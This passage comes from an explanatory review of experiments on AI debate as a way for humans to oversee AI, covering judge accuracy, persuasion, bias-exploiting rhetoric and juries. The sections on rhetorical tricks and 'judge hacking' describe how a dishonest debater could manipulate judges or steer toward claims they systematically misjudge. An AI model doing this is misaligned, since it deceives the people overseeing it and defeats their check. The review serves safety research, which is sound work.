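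To compare AI judges with people who start out wrong, the researchers instructed models to hold a true or false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. Gemini 2.5 Pro, by contrast, improved from 4% to 20% after debate when given a false belief. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that refused to change its answer may have been playing its assigned role, so these results are weaker evidence about prior beliefs than the human results are.

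### Strong opinions about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people have stronger opinions, COVID-19. From 650 candidates they selected 34 judges who accepted mainstream views on it and 34 who were sceptical. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants and could cite reference sources. The researchers ran 448 debates and 448 consultancies, each lasting three rounds, and judges could ask questions.

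| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Mainstream views | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical views | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points for both mainstream judges and sceptics. The study's headline figures, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, are the differences in accuracy between debate and consultancy, and the second is not significant (*p* = 0.2). The difference is larger for mainstream judges mainly because consultancy made them less accurate. When a consultant argued for a wrong answer against a judge's correct one, the judge switched in 60% of cases with mainstream judges and 39% with sceptics.

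The sceptics were almost as accurate as the mainstream judges before hearing any arguments, so their general outlook was evidently a poor predictor of whether they would get a particular claim right. In the experiment on unfamiliar science, by contrast, people with the false general belief started about 40 points below the others. Rahman and colleagues therefore tested people with strong opinions, but not people whose opinions regularly led them to the wrong answer. Each person also judged about 15 claims, so the 896 sessions are weaker evidence than verdicts from 896 different people.

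Debate also made judges' confidence more realistic. Their Brier score, which is lower for better estimates, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Always answering "50%" would score 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

Rahman and colleagues also gave AI judges personas that imitated people with different backgrounds and beliefs. After debates, these judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without a persona. Carro and colleagues gave models beliefs in a similar way and found no such advantage.

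### Changed minds and correct verdicts

A single AI adviser did not make people more accurate in either study, but it can be very good at changing their minds. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. AI systems were more persuasive than ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and world championship debaters.

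The human experts chose their issues, researched them in advance, practised for hours and could earn bonuses of £1,000. In a follow-up study, they used a coaching tool to practise against the AI that had beaten them and to see what it would have said at key moments, but the AI still won. The experts drew level only when the AI had to write at human speed and keep its messages to human length. The researchers conclude that its advantage came from supplying more information more quickly.

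Studies of this kind measure how far people move towards the persuader's position, not whether they end up with the correct answer. In the COVID-19 consultancies, these two outcomes differed. Judges agreed with the consultant's assigned answer 50% of the time at the start and 73% at the end, which a persuasion study would have recorded as a gain of 23 points. But judge accuracy fell by 1.4 points, because the consultants persuaded judges to accept wrong answers as well as correct ones. By the end, judges accepted 84% of the correct answers and 63% of the wrong ones.

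The earlier work by Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, which gives some reason to expect that more persuasive models will lead people to wrong verdicts. But a person can reach the right conclusion from an argument that contains errors, and most political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong.

If the AI's advantage comes from how much information it provides, an opponent should remove most of that advantage, because two copies of a model write equally fast and a word limit applies to both.

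### Rhetorical tricks in a debate

A debater's opponent may not be able to offset every kind of advantage. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories, in which one side accused the real culprit and the other an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote one side's speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment. Some versions steered the judge towards an early framing of the case. Others used logical fallacies, professional-sounding jargon or extra length.

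These changes moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the rewritten side (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2), whether that side was right or wrong. The four tricks had estimated effects of 7.1 to 11.1 points, but too few people saw each one to confirm its effect separately.

The experiment favored the tricks in two ways. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it swayed at least one of six AI judges and moved none of them in the opposite direction. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. Liu and colleagues therefore show that people can still be manipulated when they read both sides of a debate, but not that a trained opponent would fail to expose the manipulation.

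A trick that works equally well for both sides should also leave judge accuracy in self-play unchanged, because it doesn't alter the gap between a debater's two Elo ratings. But a false belief the judge already holds helps only the debater defending the wrong answer.

### Errors that judges share

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, argue that judges' random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones will not, for example when a claim plays on people's biases or emotions. They expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts of making debate safe. UK AISI's *Cognitive Science* research agenda lists several sources of systematic error, including people's individual prior beliefs, limited attention, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots.

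Konstantinos Voudouris co-wrote two 2026 papers on this problem. *AI alignment is a human problem* describes how the pace, scale and opacity of AI systems make them hard for people to supervise. *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, written with Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, considers debates that narrow a large question down to a claim small enough to judge. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, the paper argues that systematic judge errors could let a dishonest debater win such a debate, and that a diverse jury may reduce the risk.

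A judge's average accuracy understates the danger, because the debaters' moves determine which claim the judge sees. Suppose a judge is right about 80% of claims and reliably wrong about the other 20%. If the debaters picked claims at random, the judge would usually reach the right verdict. But a dishonest debater who can steer the argument towards the 20% may win every time.

Now suppose three such judges vote. If all three are wrong about the same claims, the vote changes nothing. If no claim fools more than one of them, the majority is always right. If their errors are independent, at least two of them are wrong about 10.4% of claims:

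3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

The jury has halved the number of claims that a dishonest debater can exploit, but a debater who is good enough at steering might still find one. More judges help only if most of them are right about the claim in question. If seven jurors vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right 71% of the time. If each has only a 40% chance, the majority is right 29% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

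### Juries of people

Carro and colleagues tested some of these ideas. They sorted people who had already read the same debate into 72 juries of three and worked out how each jury would have voted, first counting the votes equally and then giving more weight to the more confident judges. In separate experiments, people discussed a debate with each other or with two AI models.

| Human judges | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
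|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, equal votes | 43.1% | 62.5% | No discussion |
| Three people, votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | No discussion |
| Two to four people in discussion | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| One person in discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Both kinds of voting produced a significant rise of 19.4 points (*p* = 0.028), the largest in the study. Much of it follows from the arithmetic of majorities. If three independent judges are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability

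3*p*² − 2*p*³

Individual accuracy after debate averaged about 59% across the three experiments that supplied the voters. Applying the formula to this average gives 63%, almost exactly what equal voting achieved. When individual accuracy is below 50%, voting lowers the group's accuracy further, so it made the groups look worse before the debate as well as better afterwards.

Weighting votes by confidence added only two correct verdicts among the 72 groups, although confident people were more often right. When Carro and colleagues kept only verdicts given with at least 85% confidence after a debate, accuracy rose from 61% to 75%, but only 28% of the verdicts remained. Confidence would be a much worse guide after a consultancy, which raised people's confidence without making them more accurate.

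Voting did not overcome false beliefs that most of a group shared. In half of the groups, at least two of the three people had started with the false general belief. Debate raised these groups from 19% to 42% with equal votes and to 44% with weighted votes. Single judges with the false belief had also reached 44% after a debate, so the gain came from the debate and not from the voting.

Discussion after the debate did not help people significantly either. When they talked only to other people, their accuracy stayed almost the same while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%.

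### Juries of AI models

Voting did little to improve the accuracy of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, some instructed to hold the true general belief and some the false one. Accuracy rose from 50.5% to 53.8% with equal votes and from 52.5% to 55.3% with weighted votes, but neither increase was significant. Seven copies were no more accurate than three. This fits the prediction that a larger jury can't correct an error its members share.

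Requiring the three copies acting as judges to discuss the case and reach a consensus lowered accuracy after debate from 49% to 44%. More than half of the judges in the minority changed their answer during these discussions, compared with 5% of those in the majority. Even when consensus was not required, a lone judge with the true belief gave up a correct answer more often than a lone judge with the false belief adopted a correct answer.

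Discussion did improve the accuracy of mixed juries, in which the researchers drew seven judges from five models and gave them varied personas. Accuracy rose from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = 0.006), and judges in the minority were more likely to adopt a correct answer than to abandon one. This result qualifies the study's summary claim that no jury method significantly improved AI judges' accuracy. But the mixed jury's accuracy was 61.3% before the debate, so debate and discussion together raised it by only three percentage points. The benefit could come from the mix of models, the personas or both.

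Carro and colleagues did not test votes by mixed AI juries, which would be the most relevant combination. Their debaters argued for assigned statements and did not know what the judges believed, so they could not search for a claim that most of the jury would get wrong. That strategy is what makes systematic errors dangerous. Models seem to use information about a judge when they have it, as Carro and colleagues found in their earlier study of debaters' beliefs.
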